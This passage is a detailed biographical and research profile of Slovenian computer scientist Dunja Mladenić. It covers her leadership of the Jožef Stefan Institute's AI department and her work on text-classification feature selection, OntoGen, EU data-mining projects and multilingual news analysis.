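# Dunja Mladenić: text mining research, the Jožef Stefan Institute's AI department and AI policy work

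## Dunja Mladenić's career and the department she leads

Dunja Mladenić is a Slovenian computer scientist who works on machine learning, mainly on analysing text by computer. She heads the Department for Artificial Intelligence at the Jožef Stefan Institute, a public research institute in Ljubljana. The department has the code E3, and many people still use its older name, the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. She has spent her whole career at the institute apart from two stays at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and for most of it she has worked closely with Marko Grobelnik, another researcher there. She belongs to ONE AI, the network of experts that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on AI policy. The OECD's profile *Dunja Mladenić* lists her in the network's "technical community".

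### Machine learning, text mining and ontologies

Machine learning means building programs that work out a rule from examples, so that nobody has to write it. For a spam filter, people label thousands of messages as spam or not spam. The program compares the two groups and works out a rule, often just a weight for each word, which it applies to new mail. The rule's quality depends on how often it is right on messages the program hasn't processed before, since the program could get the old ones right by memorising them.

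Data mining applies such methods to large stores of data. In a short foreword in *Data Mining and Data Warehouses*, Mladenić and Grobelnik (2025) explain that the user of an ordinary database has to know what to ask, while the system in automatic analysis points out what might interest the user. They describe the aim as getting new knowledge from existing data.

Text mining is data mining on documents, which need preparation because they do not come as tables. The classic first step turns each document into a row of numbers, with a column for every word in the collection and a count of how often that word occurs, ignoring word order. Even a modest collection gives tens of thousands of columns, nearly all of them zero in any given row, and most of the words do not help distinguish topics. Choosing which words to keep is called feature selection, and Mladenić did much of her early research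 on it. A program can then use the rows to sort documents by topic, group similar ones or find the nearest match to a given page.

Counts of this kind don't capture what words mean, so "car" and "automobile" are two unconnected columns. An ontology supplies some of that meaning. It is a structured list of the concepts in a subject and the relations between them, in a form that a program can use. If an ontology records that Ljubljana is a city in Slovenia, a program can file an article about Ljubljana under Slovenia even if the article never names the country. Methods that attach machine-readable meaning to data in this way are called semantic technologies. Writing an ontology by hand is slow, which is one reason text miners became interested in the task.

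### Career

Mladenić came to the Jožef Stefan Institute as an undergraduate in 1987 and became a researcher there in 1992. These dates come from the institute's mid-2000s biography, *Dunja Mladenić*, which places her in the Department of Knowledge Technologies from the start. That cannot be right, because the institute only created the department in 2004. She presumably began in the laboratory where the institute's AI researchers worked in 1987, under Ivan Bratko, the best-known Slovenian AI pioneer.

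She earned all her degrees in computer science at the University of Ljubljana: a first degree in 1990, a master's in 1995 and a doctorate in 1998. Her entry in the national research database, COBISS's *PhD Dunja Mladenić*, lists these degrees and dates her employment from 1 September 1992. That month she also became a junior researcher, a doctoral student who works at a research institution under a mentor. Nada Lavrač mentored her until October 1997, according to COBISS's *PhD Nada Lavrač*. Lavrač had been at the institute since 1978 and had built medical expert systems with Bratko. The Slovenian government's portal, Slovenia.si (2026), lists Lavrač and Bratko among the founders of a "Ljubljana school" of AI, which held that people must be able to understand how a system arrives at its results. Mladenić's own applied work covered medicine, pharmacology, manufacturing and economics before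 she focused mainly on web documents.

In 1996–97, while a doctoral student, Mladenić was a visiting researcher with Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. She returned in 2000–01 as visiting faculty.

From about 1999 Mladenić took on many organising roles in her field. The main European meeting in her area is ECML PKDD, a joint conference on machine learning and on knowledge discovery in databases. According to Jožef Stefan Institute's *Dunia Mladenić* (2011), a page that she or her colleagues updated for years, she chaired its awards in 2003 and its tutorials in 2005, and was programme co-chair in 2007 and general chair in 2009, when it met at Bled in Slovenia. At the International Conference on Machine Learning, she chaired the workshops in 1999, when that conference also met at Bled, and both the workshops and the tutorials in 2003. Between 2000 and 2003 she coordinated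 Sol-Eu-Net, a European data-mining project with twelve partners in seven countries.

Mladenić was president of the Slovenian Artificial Intelligence Society (SLAIS) from 2010 to 2014. She sat on the Jožef Stefan Institute's Scientific Council from 2013 to 2017, serving as vice president for the last two years. She teaches at the Jožef Stefan International Postgraduate School and has held posts at universities including Ljubljana, Primorska and Zagreb in Croatia. She has evaluated project proposals for the European Commission, the US National Science Foundation and the research funders of Finland, Sweden and Ireland. She also has a longstanding interest in the position of women in science, and was the Slovenian member of Enwise, a European Commission expert group on women scientists in Central and Eastern Europe and the Baltic states.

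### How E3 came about

AI at the institute goes back to September 1970, when three young electrical engineers, including Bratko, asked a head of department for work and were given an unfinished, windowless attic to work in. By Bratko's account in Slovenia.si, they had a library and a few papers and books to learn from. *Research organisations*, a history by the society SLAIS, dates the start of research to 1972.

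The institute then reorganised its AI research several times. It formally founded an AI Group in 1979 and made it the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1985. In 1995 it merged that laboratory with another for language and speech technology to form the Department of Intelligent Systems. In 2004 it regrouped this department and a computer technologies laboratory into two new departments, Knowledge Technologies under Lavrač and Intelligent Systems under Matjaž Gams. Mladenić moved to Knowledge Technologies with Lavrač.

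Mladenić has led E3 since it began as a laboratory in 2011. SLAIS records her as head of the new AI Laboratory formed that year and of the department it became in 2020. The laboratory of 1985 was a different body with the same name, and several present departments descend from it. COBISS lists 1992 as her starting date at E3, but that is the date she was hired, shown against her current group. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Artificial Intelligence E3* page listed her as head of department in August 2026, and COBISS still listed her as an active researcher there on 28 September.

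COBISS's *Odsek za umetno inteligenco*, the entry under the department's Slovene name, listed 38 people in November 2025, of whom 29 were researchers and nine were expert or technical associates. Twenty-two of the 38 had doctorates. Grobelnik says the research group he manages has 50 people in an undated résumé, *Curriculum Vitae*, on the website of FBK, an Italian research foundation. Students and project staff might explain the difference. Not everyone on the COBISS list works at the department full time, so the headcount somewhat overstates its size.

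The department works on text, web pages and data that mix several media, on data that a program must analyse as it arrives, on visualisation, and on semantic and language technologies. Linguistics is a bigger part of its work than its name suggests. Six of its 38 people are linguists, and the projects in its entry include a new grammar of standard Slovene and a study of which Slovene words habitually go together. With the institute's communications department and its centre for knowledge transfer, E3 also set up a laboratory for wireless sensor networks, with uses in energy, transport and logistics. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Department for Artificial Intelligence* home page also lists ties to five companies, including Quintelligence and Cycorp Europe, and to Stanford and University College London.

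E3 and the Department of Knowledge Technologies, which Sašo Džeroski has led since 2021, both work on machine learning, text mining and language, but they differ in emphasis. As the Jožef Stefan Institute describes it, Knowledge Technologies also works on software that helps people choose between options (decision support) and on computational scientific discovery, in which a program searches for equations that fit a set of measurements. Its applications lean towards the sciences, including ecology, drug design, medicine and Earth observation, while E3 focuses more on the web, live data, sensors and commercial partners.

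The separation is also incomplete. Slovenia's research agency funds long-term work through multi-year research programmes, and the only current one in Mladenić's entry is Knowledge Technologies, which Džeroski heads for the 2022 to 2027 period. She has belonged to it since 2004 and stayed in it when her own laboratory was founded and later became a department. She is therefore Džeroski's equal on the organisation chart but does this part of her research in a programme he leads.

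### The partnership with Marko Grobelnik

Grobelnik says he started at the institute in April 1996, but COBISS's *Marko Grobelnik* lists him as employed there from March 1997, at half time. Mladenić's entry lists her at 120 per cent. The earliest national project in both entries, a study of Slovenian firms and banks in the transition from socialism, ran from 1996 to 2000, so their collaboration goes back to the second half of the 1990s. It has been unusually close, with 22 of the 25 national projects in Grobelnik's entry also appearing in hers. Mladenić headed four of those 22, and Grobelnik headed none.

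Mladenić formally ranks far above Marko Grobelnik. She is head of department and a research counsellor, the top research grade in Slovenia. The database classes him as a "junior expert or technical associate", an odd label for someone with three decades at the institute and more than 480 catalogued publications. His own résumé and a 2022 speaker's biography, OECD's *Marko Grobelnik*, both list him as co-leader of the AI Laboratory. That is probably a fair account of how the department works, though only Mladenić holds the post of head. Grobelnik is also chief executive of Quintelligence, one of the department's partner companies, and represents Slovenia on several international AI bodies.

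Grobelnik also does most of the public speaking. In autumn 2026, the news column beside the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Architecture* page on the department's website listed seven items about AI in the media and at public events, all of them featuring Grobelnik and none Mladenić. It would be a mistake to treat his remarks on humanoid robots or Chinese chips as her views or the department's position.

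Mladenić and Grobelnik work together on SiKDD, a small Slovenian conference on data mining that she was already co-organising in 1999. It is part of Information Society, a yearly gathering in Ljubljana. They edited the volume for the meeting of 6 October 2025 and jointly signed its foreword. Mladenić co-wrote nine of the volume's 29 papers, on subjects from medical case reports to motorway traffic. She wrote three of the nine with Grobelnik and others, including an attempt to forecast ski jumps.

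### Publications, citations and doctoral students

In September 2026, COBISS's *Projects / Programmes* pages listed 724 publications for Mladenić. The catalogue counts nearly everything, including edited proceedings and reports. Only 161 of the items link to Scopus and 84 to Web of Science, the two large commercial citation indexes. Those 84 have 1,251 citations in Web of Science. The table gives the Scopus figures for Mladenić and Grobelnik, for her former mentor, and for E3 as a whole. A ten-year h-index of 23 means 23 works with at least 23 citations each, in a count covering the last ten years.

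| | Date of figures | Works in Scopus | Citations | Without self-citations | Ten-year h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mladenić | 28 September 2026 | 161 | 3,150 | 2,935 | 23 |
| Grobelnik | 13 April 2026 | 87 | 1,612 | 1,445 | 15 |
| Lavrač | 1 August 2026 | 231 | 5,697 | 5,000 | 27 |
| E3 as a whole | 10 November 2025 | 557 | 57,293 | 56,446 | 82 |

These are solid figures for her field, with about twice Grobelnik's citations and somewhat over half of Lavrač's. The department's total is roughly eighteen times her own. Its staff list includes Jurij (Jure) Leskovec, the Stanford computer scientist who works on large networks, and John Shawe-Taylor of University College London. Their papers very likely account for most of the total, so the E3 figure is not a good measure of Mladenić's own influence.

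COBISS also lists six doctoral students she mentored as junior researchers: Janez Brank (from 2002), Blaž Fortuna (2006), Blaž Novak (2008), Tadej Štajner (2010), Janez Starc (2012) and Jakob Jelenčič (2019). It shows a doctorate for all but Novak and Štajner. The list covers only junior researchers, so it may well leave out students she supervised on other terms. Brank and Jelenčič were still in the department in November 2025, and each had a paper with her in that year's SiKDD volume.

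## Research on classifying text and web pages, 1996–2004

Mladenić's early research dealt mostly with which words a program should use to decide whether a document belongs in a category. Mladenić and Grobelnik (2013) recall in *Automatic Text Analysis by Artificial Intelligence* that phrases such as "machine learning" add still more columns in the data to those for single words. Most categories are also small. If only one document in a hundred belongs in a category, the program has very few examples of documents that belong to learn from. A program that always answered "no" would be right 99% of the time but would never find a document that belongs.

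### Personal WebWatcher

Mladenić first worked on this problem in Personal WebWatcher, a browsing assistant that learned the interests of one person. She described it in a 1996 technical report and developed it as part of the text-learning group's work at Carnegie Mellon. An earlier system there, WebWatcher, used the behaviour of past visitors to a website to help later ones.

The system ran as a proxy server, a program that handles every page request between the browser and the web. *How to Approach Data Analysis of Texts* (Mladenić, 2004) describes its parts. When the user asked for a page, the proxy fetched it. A component called the adviser extracted the hyperlinks, and a classifier scored how likely the user was to click on each one. The adviser then highlighted the promising links and passed the altered page to the browser. Separately, a learner built the classifier's model of the user's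 interests from the pages they had visited.

Staff (2001) explains in *The Architecture of a Generic AHS*, a University of Malta lecture on the system, that the classifier would ideally have judged the page behind each link, but fetching those pages while the user waited took too long. Mladenić therefore represented each link as a short document made up of the link text, the words around it and the headings above it. Links the user had clicked on were positive examples and all the others were negative. She acknowledged that this was an approximation, since people don't click on everything that interests them.

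### Scoring words for a rare category

To choose the words, Mladenić borrowed the odds ratio from information retrieval, the study of search. For a word w it is

log [ P(w|pos)(1 − P(w|neg)) / ((1 − P(w|pos)) P(w|neg)) ]

Here P(w|pos) is the probability that w occurs in a document in the category, and P(w|neg) is the probability that it occurs in a document outside it. The score is zero if the word is equally common in both groups, positive if it is more common in the category, and negative if it is more common outside it.

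The usual alternative in machine learning was information gain, which measures, in bits, how much knowing whether the word is present reduces uncertainty about the category. It gives evidence against the category the same weight as evidence for it.

An invented collection of 10,000 documents, of which 100 are positive, shows how far apart the two scores can be.

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
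| Positive documents containing it | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Negative documents containing it | 99 of 9,900 (1%) | 5,940 of 9,900 (60%) |
| Information gain | 0.0059 bits | 0.0079 bits |
| Odds ratio (natural logarithm) | 3.2 | −2.6 |

Word B has the higher information gain because it appears in more than half the collection and hardly any of those documents are positive. But of the 4,050 documents without B, only 90, or about 2%, are positive. Word A occurs in just 119 documents, but 20 of them, or 17%, are positive, so A is much more useful for finding the rare category.

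The difference matters even more with naive Bayes, the classifier Mladenić used. Naive Bayes starts from the category's share of all documents and adjusts it for each word that occurs, treating the words as independent. In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 99. If the classifier uses the table's percentages as its word probabilities, one occurrence of A multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the probability to 17%. A second word with the same ratio as A would raise it to 80%. An occurrence of B divides the odds by six, and its absence changes nothing, because this version of naive Bayes ignores missing words. A program that kept only words like B could therefore never raise a document's probability above the starting 1%, and it would reject every positive document.

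In *Feature Subset Selection in Text-Learning* (1998), Mladenić found much the same thing in real data. She used the browsing records of two people from HomeNet, a field trial of home internet use. One had clicked on 10.4% of 2,528 links, and the other on 4.4% of 2,221. Each record contained about 4,000 different words. She compared seven ways of scoring words: information gain, the odds ratio and three variants of it, plain frequency, and random scores as a baseline. For each, she trained on 70% of the links and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times.

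The odds ratio and two of its variants did best, using 60 to 200 words, or 2% to 5% of the total. Information gain did worse than random scores for most sizes of word list. Mladenić found that most of its top-ranked words never occurred in a link the user had clicked on, so the rows representing clicked links were almost all zeros.

The test gave little evidence of how useful the assistant was. For the second user, the best accuracy was 96.6%, but predicting "no click" every time would have given 95.6%. Mladenić also reported the information score, a measure co-developed by Ivan Bratko that gives no credit for guessing the more common answer. The best values were 0.043 for one user and 0.005 for the other, where zero means the predictions added no information. With only two users, it is hard to say how well the system would have worked for anyone else.

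### The Yahoo classifier

Yahoo's web directory offered far more data. People had filed hundreds of thousands of pages under a tree of headings, so every page came with a label that Mladenić did not have to supply. The publication list on the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Semantic Technology* page credits her alone with the 1998 conference paper *Turning Yahoo into an Automatic Web-Page Classifier*. She developed the system further with Grobelnik, and Mladenić and Grobelnik (1999), in *Assigning Keywords to Documents Using Machine Learning*, set out how it worked:

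1. They took the pages under five of Yahoo's fourteen top-level headings. Entertainment, the largest, had 79,011 pages in 8,081 categories. Reference, the smallest, had 1,995 pages in 129 categories.
2. They removed common words such as "the", then made a feature of every remaining word, and every sequence of up to five words, that occurred at least four times. "Word for Windows" became the two-word feature "Word Windows".
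3. They treated each category as a separate yes-or-no question. Each had its own positive examples, and all the categories under one top-level heading shared the same negative ones.
4. For each category they ranked the features by odds ratio, kept only the best, and trained a naive Bayes classifier on them. In Entertainment they kept 58 of 30,998 features on average, and in Reference 49 of 928.
5. To label a new page, the system followed only the promising branches of the tree and accepted categories with a probability of at least 0.95. The headings on the way down to a category served as its keywords, so the Machine Learning category also carried Science, Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence.

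Mladenić and Grobelnik tested the system on several hundred pages held out of the training data. About 42% of the keywords it proposed were correct (its precision), and it found about 82% of the correct ones (its recall). That is good enough for a tool that suggests keywords to a human editor, but if the system had filed pages by itself, more than half its labels would have been wrong. They chose this balance deliberately, reasoning that a person can ignore a few wrong keywords more easily than search through thousands for a missing one.

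Keeping few words also improved accuracy. Mladenić and Grobelnik had earlier compared six ways of scoring words on Yahoo data in *Feature Selection for Classification Based on Text Hierarchy* (1998). They got their best results with the odds ratio and a fairly small set of words, and performance dropped substantially as they added more. *Feature Selection on Hierarchy of Web Documents* (2003), their journal article on the Yahoo work, reached the same conclusion.

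At the International Conference on Machine Learning, Mladenić and Grobelnik (1999) presented *Feature Selection for Unbalanced Class Distribution and Naive Bayes*, which compared eleven scores for selecting features on problems where only about 1% to 10% of the documents belong to the category and missing one is worse than raising a false alarm. They concluded that a score should suit both the problem and the classifier. Brank, Mladenić and colleagues (2008) reported in *Feature Selection for the Classification of Large Document Collections* that choosing words by odds ratio gave consistent and statistically significant improvements over using every word. They also reported that keeping between 0.2% and 5% of the features in the Yahoo experiments raised the F2 measure from 0.13 to 0.6. F2 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to recall.

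### Choosing words by a linear classifier's weights

The odds ratio, however, overrates very rare words. Suppose a word in the invented collection occurs in four positive documents and nowhere else. To avoid dividing by zero in such cases, Mladenić and her colleagues replaced a zero probability with 1/n², where n is the number of training documents. This gives the word a score of about 15, against 3.2 for word A, although it would help with only four documents. Like information gain, the odds ratio scores each word separately, without accounting for the information other words already provide.

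From 2002 Mladenić worked on an alternative in which one classifier chooses the words for another. She worked with Grobelnik, her doctoral student Janez Brank, and Nataša Milić-Frayling of Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. Brank is first author of the 2002 report and the 2008 article, and Mladenić is first author of a 2004 conference paper.

A linear classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a document (allowing for how often each occurs) and labels the document positive if the total passes a threshold. Mladenić and her colleagues used a linear support vector machine (SVM), which sets all the weights together to leave the widest possible gap between positive and negative documents. A word with a weight near zero, whether positive or negative, hardly affects the result, so it seems safe to drop.

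In *Feature Selection Using Linear Support Vector Machines* (2002), Brank, Grobelnik and colleagues used this to save memory. They trained an SVM on a sample of the documents, dropped the words with the smallest weights, and trained again on a larger set, since each document now took up less space. The data came from an archive of 806,791 Reuters news stories from 1996 and 1997. They trained on 118,924 of the earlier stories, tested on all 302,323 later ones, and measured the results on 16 of the archive's 103 categories.

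They reported F1, which weights precision and recall equally, averaged over the categories. With enough memory for the whole training set at about 80 different words per story, F1 was 0.690. With half the memory, training on half the stories at 80 words each gave 0.673, while training on all of them at about 40 words each gave 0.684. At a sixteenth of the memory, halving the words per story and doubling the number of stories raised F1 from 0.564 to 0.631. Cutting more words to fit more stories did not generally help, and very short word lists made the results worse again.

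Mladenić, Brank and colleagues (2004), in *Feature Selection Using Linear Classifier Weights*, then asked whether the best words depend on the classifier that will use them. They tried naive Bayes, the SVM and the perceptron, an older linear classifier that corrects its weights one document at a time. The 2008 article gives the best result each method of choosing words achieved with naive Bayes:

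| Words chosen by | Average words left per story | Words kept per category | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights | 5 | 259 | 0.542 |
| Perceptron weights | 10 | 910 | 0.501 |
| Odds ratio | 20 | 10,571 | 0.468 |
| Information gain | 2.5 | 67 | 0.465 |

Naive Bayes scored only about 0.38 when it used all the words, and every method of selecting words improved on that. In the 1990s, Mladenić had attributed the odds ratio's success to how well it suited naive Bayes, but here the SVM's weights easily beat it with that same classifier. She and her co-authors now proposed that the sophistication of a score matters more than its match with the classifier. The earlier experiments had not included a method that weighed all the words together, so the odds ratio may well have been the best option she had then. On the Reuters stories, it also performed about the same as information gain, which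 it had beaten by a wide margin in the earlier experiments.

The choice of classifier still mattered. The perceptron lost accuracy quickly as words were removed, and it did best with words chosen by its own weights, which Brank and colleagues acknowledged as a possible objection to their conclusion. The SVM did best with nearly all the words, but it lost only a few percent when stories were cut to ten words each. At about two words per story, choosing words by odds ratio worked better than choosing them by the SVM's own weights. Even with the best words found for it, naive Bayes stayed far below the SVM's 0.69. Switching to a better classifier therefore raised accuracy more than improving the word list did, and the strongest remaining reason to select words was to save memory.

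### From chosen words to learned representations

All of this work treats words as unrelated columns, a limitation that learned word representations have largely removed. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced in 2013, learns a few hundred numbers for each word from the words that usually appear near it, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. Google's 2018 model BERT computes the numbers in context, so "bank" gets different numbers in "river bank" and "savings bank". Developers could train such a model on huge amounts of unlabelled text and then adapt it to a set of categories with comparatively few labelled examples.

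Large language models can now often sort documents using only a written description of the categories, without labelled examples. In much of the field, researchers no longer use hand-designed scores to choose words. Word counts and linear classifiers remain useful when a system must be very fast or cheap to run, or when someone needs to check which words led to a decision. Rare categories are still difficult for newer methods, since a model that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate if only 1% of documents belong to the category.

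## Ontologies, multilingual news and European projects, 2000–2026

While Mladenić was comparing ways to choose words, she was also trying, through Sol-Eu-Net, to get companies and public bodies to use data mining. The project ran from 2000 to 2003 under FP5, the EU's fifth multi-year framework programme for research.

### Sol-Eu-Net

Sol-Eu-Net combined data mining with decision support. Its partners planned to work as a "virtual enterprise", according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. A customer would bring a problem, and experts from several countries would form a team over the internet, solve it and disband. The plan was based on the belief that "teams, not hierarchies, do the real work". The partners also meant to train customers and to develop a method for using data mining and decision support together.

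The twelve partners included the universities of Oxford, Bristol, Leuven and Porto, the Czech Technical University in Prague, and three Slovenian companies. About 60 people took part. CORDIS has no figures for the project's cost or the EU's contribution.

Mladenić's role in Sol-Eu-Net is less clear than her biographies suggest. The project's CORDIS entry lists Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, as coordinator and the Jožef Stefan Institute as one of eleven participants. But *From data to dating*, a CORDIS article on the finished project, calls Mladenić "project coordinator". Oddly, the entry names Fraunhofer IAF, a semiconductor research institute, and gives it a Munich address with a Freiburg postcode. In *Data Mining and Decision Support*, a review of the book that came out of the project, Bawden (2005) judged from the book's editors and authors that the Jožef Stefan Institute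 was a main influence. Fraunhofer probably held the contract with the European Commission while Mladenić ran the work. It is therefore fair to say that she coordinated the project, but not that her institute was formally in charge.

Mladenić, Lavrač and colleagues, in *The Sol-Eu-Net Project Data Mining Lessons Learned*, list ten problems the teams worked on, including forecasting what Czech health spas would need, finding groups of patients at risk of heart disease, and making a Portuguese statistics office's website easier to use. For another customer, an online dating agency, the researchers compared the pairs it had matched with how often those pairs exchanged messages, looking for patterns that would improve the matching. Grobelnik admitted that any improvement was hard to measure, because couples who got on well soon stopped writing through the agency.

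Seven partners worked on 20 years of British road accident records for Hampshire County Council. The Leuven team mapped how the locations of accidents had changed over time, which also exposed doubtful grid references. The Prague team found links between particular roads and types of accident, and the Ljubljana team identified the most common types. John Bullas of the council thought the methods held "considerable promise", but local experts were still checking whether the findings had any practical value.

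In interviews with Mladenić and colleagues, the partners complained mainly of poor communication. The accident project began with a two-day workshop in Bristol in June 2002, which everyone there thought should have lasted at least a week. Contact then dropped off over the summer. The partners had an online system for sharing tasks and results but didn't use it regularly. Researchers did not want to show their failures, so they worked alone until they had something good, and some never posted results at all. Each partner also prepared the data in its own way, which made results hard to reproduce.

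Most of the data-mining teams also lacked a strong, committed leader. This finding is awkward for a project founded on the idea that teams matter more than hierarchies, and Mladenić deserves credit for putting her name to it as coordinator. But the paper is an account by insiders and gives no figures on how often the work saved a customer money or changed a decision.

CORDIS's *Data Mining and decision support for business competitiveness* lists one exploitable result, a small program for viewing models. Several data-mining packages could already save their models in a common format called PMML, and the viewer let people inspect and evaluate those models without buying the package that produced them. Mladenić co-edited the project's book, which Kluwer published in 2003.

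### From a publisher's archive to OntoGen

One Sol-Eu-Net customer, Slovenia's biggest publishing house, had a problem much closer to Mladenić's own research. It wanted to search its teaching materials, which were by many authors and in several file formats, and sort them by subject. Part of the collection already had a subject tree, but no description of what belonged under each subject. The researchers used a search engine to match documents to these subjects. Where no tree existed, a program split the documents into two groups by similarity, then kept splitting each group until a stopping rule applied. The researchers described the result as a good starting point for human editors.

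OntoGen developed this way of working into a general tool. Mladenić's doctoral student Blaž Fortuna is the first author of the main papers on it, with Grobelnik and Mladenić as co-authors. *System for semi-automatic ontology construction* (Fortuna, Grobelnik and Mladenić, 2006) describes an early version that suggested topics to the user and analysed them in real time. Ontology editors of the time, such as Stanford's Protégé, left nearly all of that work to the user.

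OntoGen builds topic ontologies, which consist of topics and the relations between them. They are simpler than ontologies with logical rules that a program can reason from. Fortuna, Grobelnik and Mladenić (2007), in *OntoGen*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The user loads a collection of documents. The program turns each into a row of word weights, with lower weights for words that are common across the collection.
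2. The user selects a concept to divide. At first there is only one, which covers every document. The user also chooses how many groups the program should make.
3. The program forms the groups by k-means clustering. It sets a centre for each group, assigns every document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.
4. The program describes each group with its main keywords and shows how many documents it contains.
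5. The user ticks the groups worth keeping, which become sub-concepts, and can rename them.
6. The user corrects mistakes by moving documents in or out of a concept, or by moving a whole concept elsewhere in the tree. The program marks in red any document that is in a sub-concept but missing from the concept above it.
7. The user selects another concept and starts again from step 2.

The program also uses latent semantic indexing, which merges columns for words that tend to occur in the same documents, so "car" and "automobile" count as related.

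OntoGen offers two keyword lists for each concept. The first contains the words that best describe the concept's documents, and the second contains the words that best separate it from neighbouring concepts. The program finds the second list with a support vector machine, which Mladenić was also using to choose words. In a collection about companies, "insurance" would describe both life insurers and car insurers, but only "life" or "car" would distinguish them. The second list takes longer to compute, so the program produces it only on request.

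Clustering cannot determine what kind of grouping the user wants. The same news stories could be grouped by country or by subject, for example. OntoGen therefore also lets users start from their own idea. They type a query, and the program shows them documents one at a time so they can mark whether each belongs to the concept. It picks borderline documents, because the answers to those are the most informative, and refines the concept after every answer, a method called active learning. Users can also draw a new concept on a map that places similar documents close together. On a map of insurance companies, for example, the documents formed three clear clusters: reinsurance, life insurance, and home and car insurance.

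Fortuna and colleagues reported a trial at the University of Rijeka in Croatia with 48 computing students and 43 students of psychology and education. After a demonstration, the students built one ontology from 7,177 company descriptions and two from 5,000 Reuters stories, one by geography and one by topic. Each session took about 90 minutes. The students' general impression was between "mostly good" and "very good" on a five-step scale from "not good at all" to "excellent". They liked how easily the tool handled large collections and how much control it gave them. They also found it abstract, sometimes slow and rather ugly, with too few instructions. The picture became cluttered as they added concepts, and several students asked for more colours.

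The trial is decent evidence that people without a background in text mining could use OntoGen, but much weaker evidence that it saves time. Although students said it did, they didn't do the same task in an ordinary editor, and the published results include no completion times or ontology quality scores. The 2007 paper also mentions earlier commercial case studies in business, legislation and digital libraries, where users found that OntoGen made ontologies much easier and less expensive to build.

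According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Description of OntoGen*, OntoGen was free for research and came both as a standalone program and as part of OntoStudio, a commercial ontology editor. Mladenić supervised the doctoral thesis that followed, Fortuna's *Semi-automatic ontology construction* (2011), which treated building an ontology as a sequence of operations that a program can discover with the user's help.

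### The department's other software

OntoGen was one of a family of tools, most of which deal with text. The Jožef Stefan Institute credits them to the department as a whole, and Mladenić's personal share in each is unclear. The team built OntoGen on Text-Garden, a suite of text-mining programs. Document-Atlas draws visual maps of complex data. AnswerArt searches large databases by meaning, and Enrycher adds machine-readable meaning to plain text. SearchPoint is a portal for browsing the web visually and in context. Contextify helps people manage e-mail and contacts. The department also develops VideoLectures.NET, an educational website, with the institute's centre for knowledge transfer.

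### Matching news in different languages

The department later applied the same ideas to multilingual news. But an English article and a Slovene article about the same earthquake share almost no words apart from names, so a program that compares word counts will treat them as unrelated.

One common solution uses Wikipedia, which links its articles on the same subject across languages. The program compares each news story with Wikipedia articles in the story's own language and records a score for each subject. The story then becomes a row of subjects instead of words, and rows from different languages are comparable. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which OntoGen also uses. For rows of positive numbers it runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical proportions. The scores in this example are invented:

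| Story | Earthquake | Zagreb | Football | Similarity to the English story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: earthquake in Zagreb | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Slovene: the same earthquake | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Slovene: football match in Zagreb | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.37 |

A high score only shows that two stories are about similar things. Zagreb might have two earthquakes in a year, and reports of the second would look much like reports of the first. To tell whether two stories report the same event, a program also has to compare details such as dates, places and the people named.

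Mladenić has worked on the comparison step. *Dunja Mladenic*, an online bibliography of at least 198 of her papers up to 2024, includes a 2019 journal article on estimating the similarity of documents in different languages and generating dictionaries from "comparable corpora". These are collections of texts in two languages that cover the same subjects but aren't translations of each other, such as two language editions of Wikipedia. They are useful for a small language such as Slovene, for which professional translations are scarce but articles on the same subjects are fairly easy to find. In 2022 she published a paper on explaining why a search across languages rates a document as relevant.

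The best-known system of this kind from Ljubljana is Event Registry, which collects online news in many languages and groups articles by the event they report. Gregor Leban, Blaž Fortuna, Janez Brank and Marko Grobelnik introduced it in 2014. Mladenić was not a co-author, but she led the laboratory and had supervised both Fortuna and Brank. From 2012 to 2014 the laboratory also coordinated XLike, an EU project on extracting knowledge from text across languages.

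Her own news research has dealt more with how media outlets behave. The papers in *Dunja Mladenic* include a 2018 method for estimating how important a news event is and how close it is to its readers, and a 2021 dataset for studying which events an outlet chooses to cover. Studying that choice requires articles already grouped by event, because an outlet's omissions can be identified only by comparing its coverage with what others reported. A 2022 paper examined how news of different events spreads and what hinders it, and two 2023 papers describe attempts to predict political bias from headlines alone, one of them using headlines in several languages.

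### Causalify

From July 2019 to June 2022, Mladenić headed Causalify, a national project on causality in global social dynamics. Its Slovene title refers more specifically to the dynamics of world events. Moving from grouping news to explaining it is hard because one event can regularly precede another without causing it. For example, if reports of power cuts often come shortly before reports of crop failures, a program could learn to predict one from the other. But a heatwave might have caused both, and preventing the power cuts would not save the crops. Journalists also do not always report events in the order they happened, which makes causes harder to identify.

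COBISS lists Mladenić as head of seven of the 31 national projects in her entry. Only two of the seven, Causalify and a study of large text collections from 1999 to 2001, are coded as basic research. Most of the others were target research projects, which Slovenian ministries help fund to inform policy. They include an atlas of Slovenian science (2010–13) and, more recently, an observatory for Slovenian AI.

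### Checking products in factories

In recent years Mladenić has also worked on manufacturing, including visual inspection, in which software checks images of products for defects. Her bibliography lists several papers on it from 2021 to 2024, the latest being *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection in Manufacturing*. From 2021 to 2023 the department was a partner in STAR, an EU project on safe and trusted AI for production lines.

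Active learning here works much as it did in OntoGen. Inspectors have to label pictures before a program can learn from them, and their time is valuable, so the program selects only the pictures it can classify with the least confidence for them to label. Faulty products are also far rarer than good ones on most production lines, which is another version of the rare-category problem from her work in the 1990s.

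Calibration is about whether the program's stated probabilities can be trusted. Suppose it passes 8,000 items and gives each a 99% chance of being sound. If it is well calibrated, about 80 faulty items will get through. If only 95% of the items are sound, 400 faulty ones will. A factory that lets the program pass items without a human check therefore needs good calibration as well as high average accuracy. Checking calibration normally requires more labelled pictures, which takes up some of the time that active learning was supposed to save.

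### EU projects since Sol-Eu-Net

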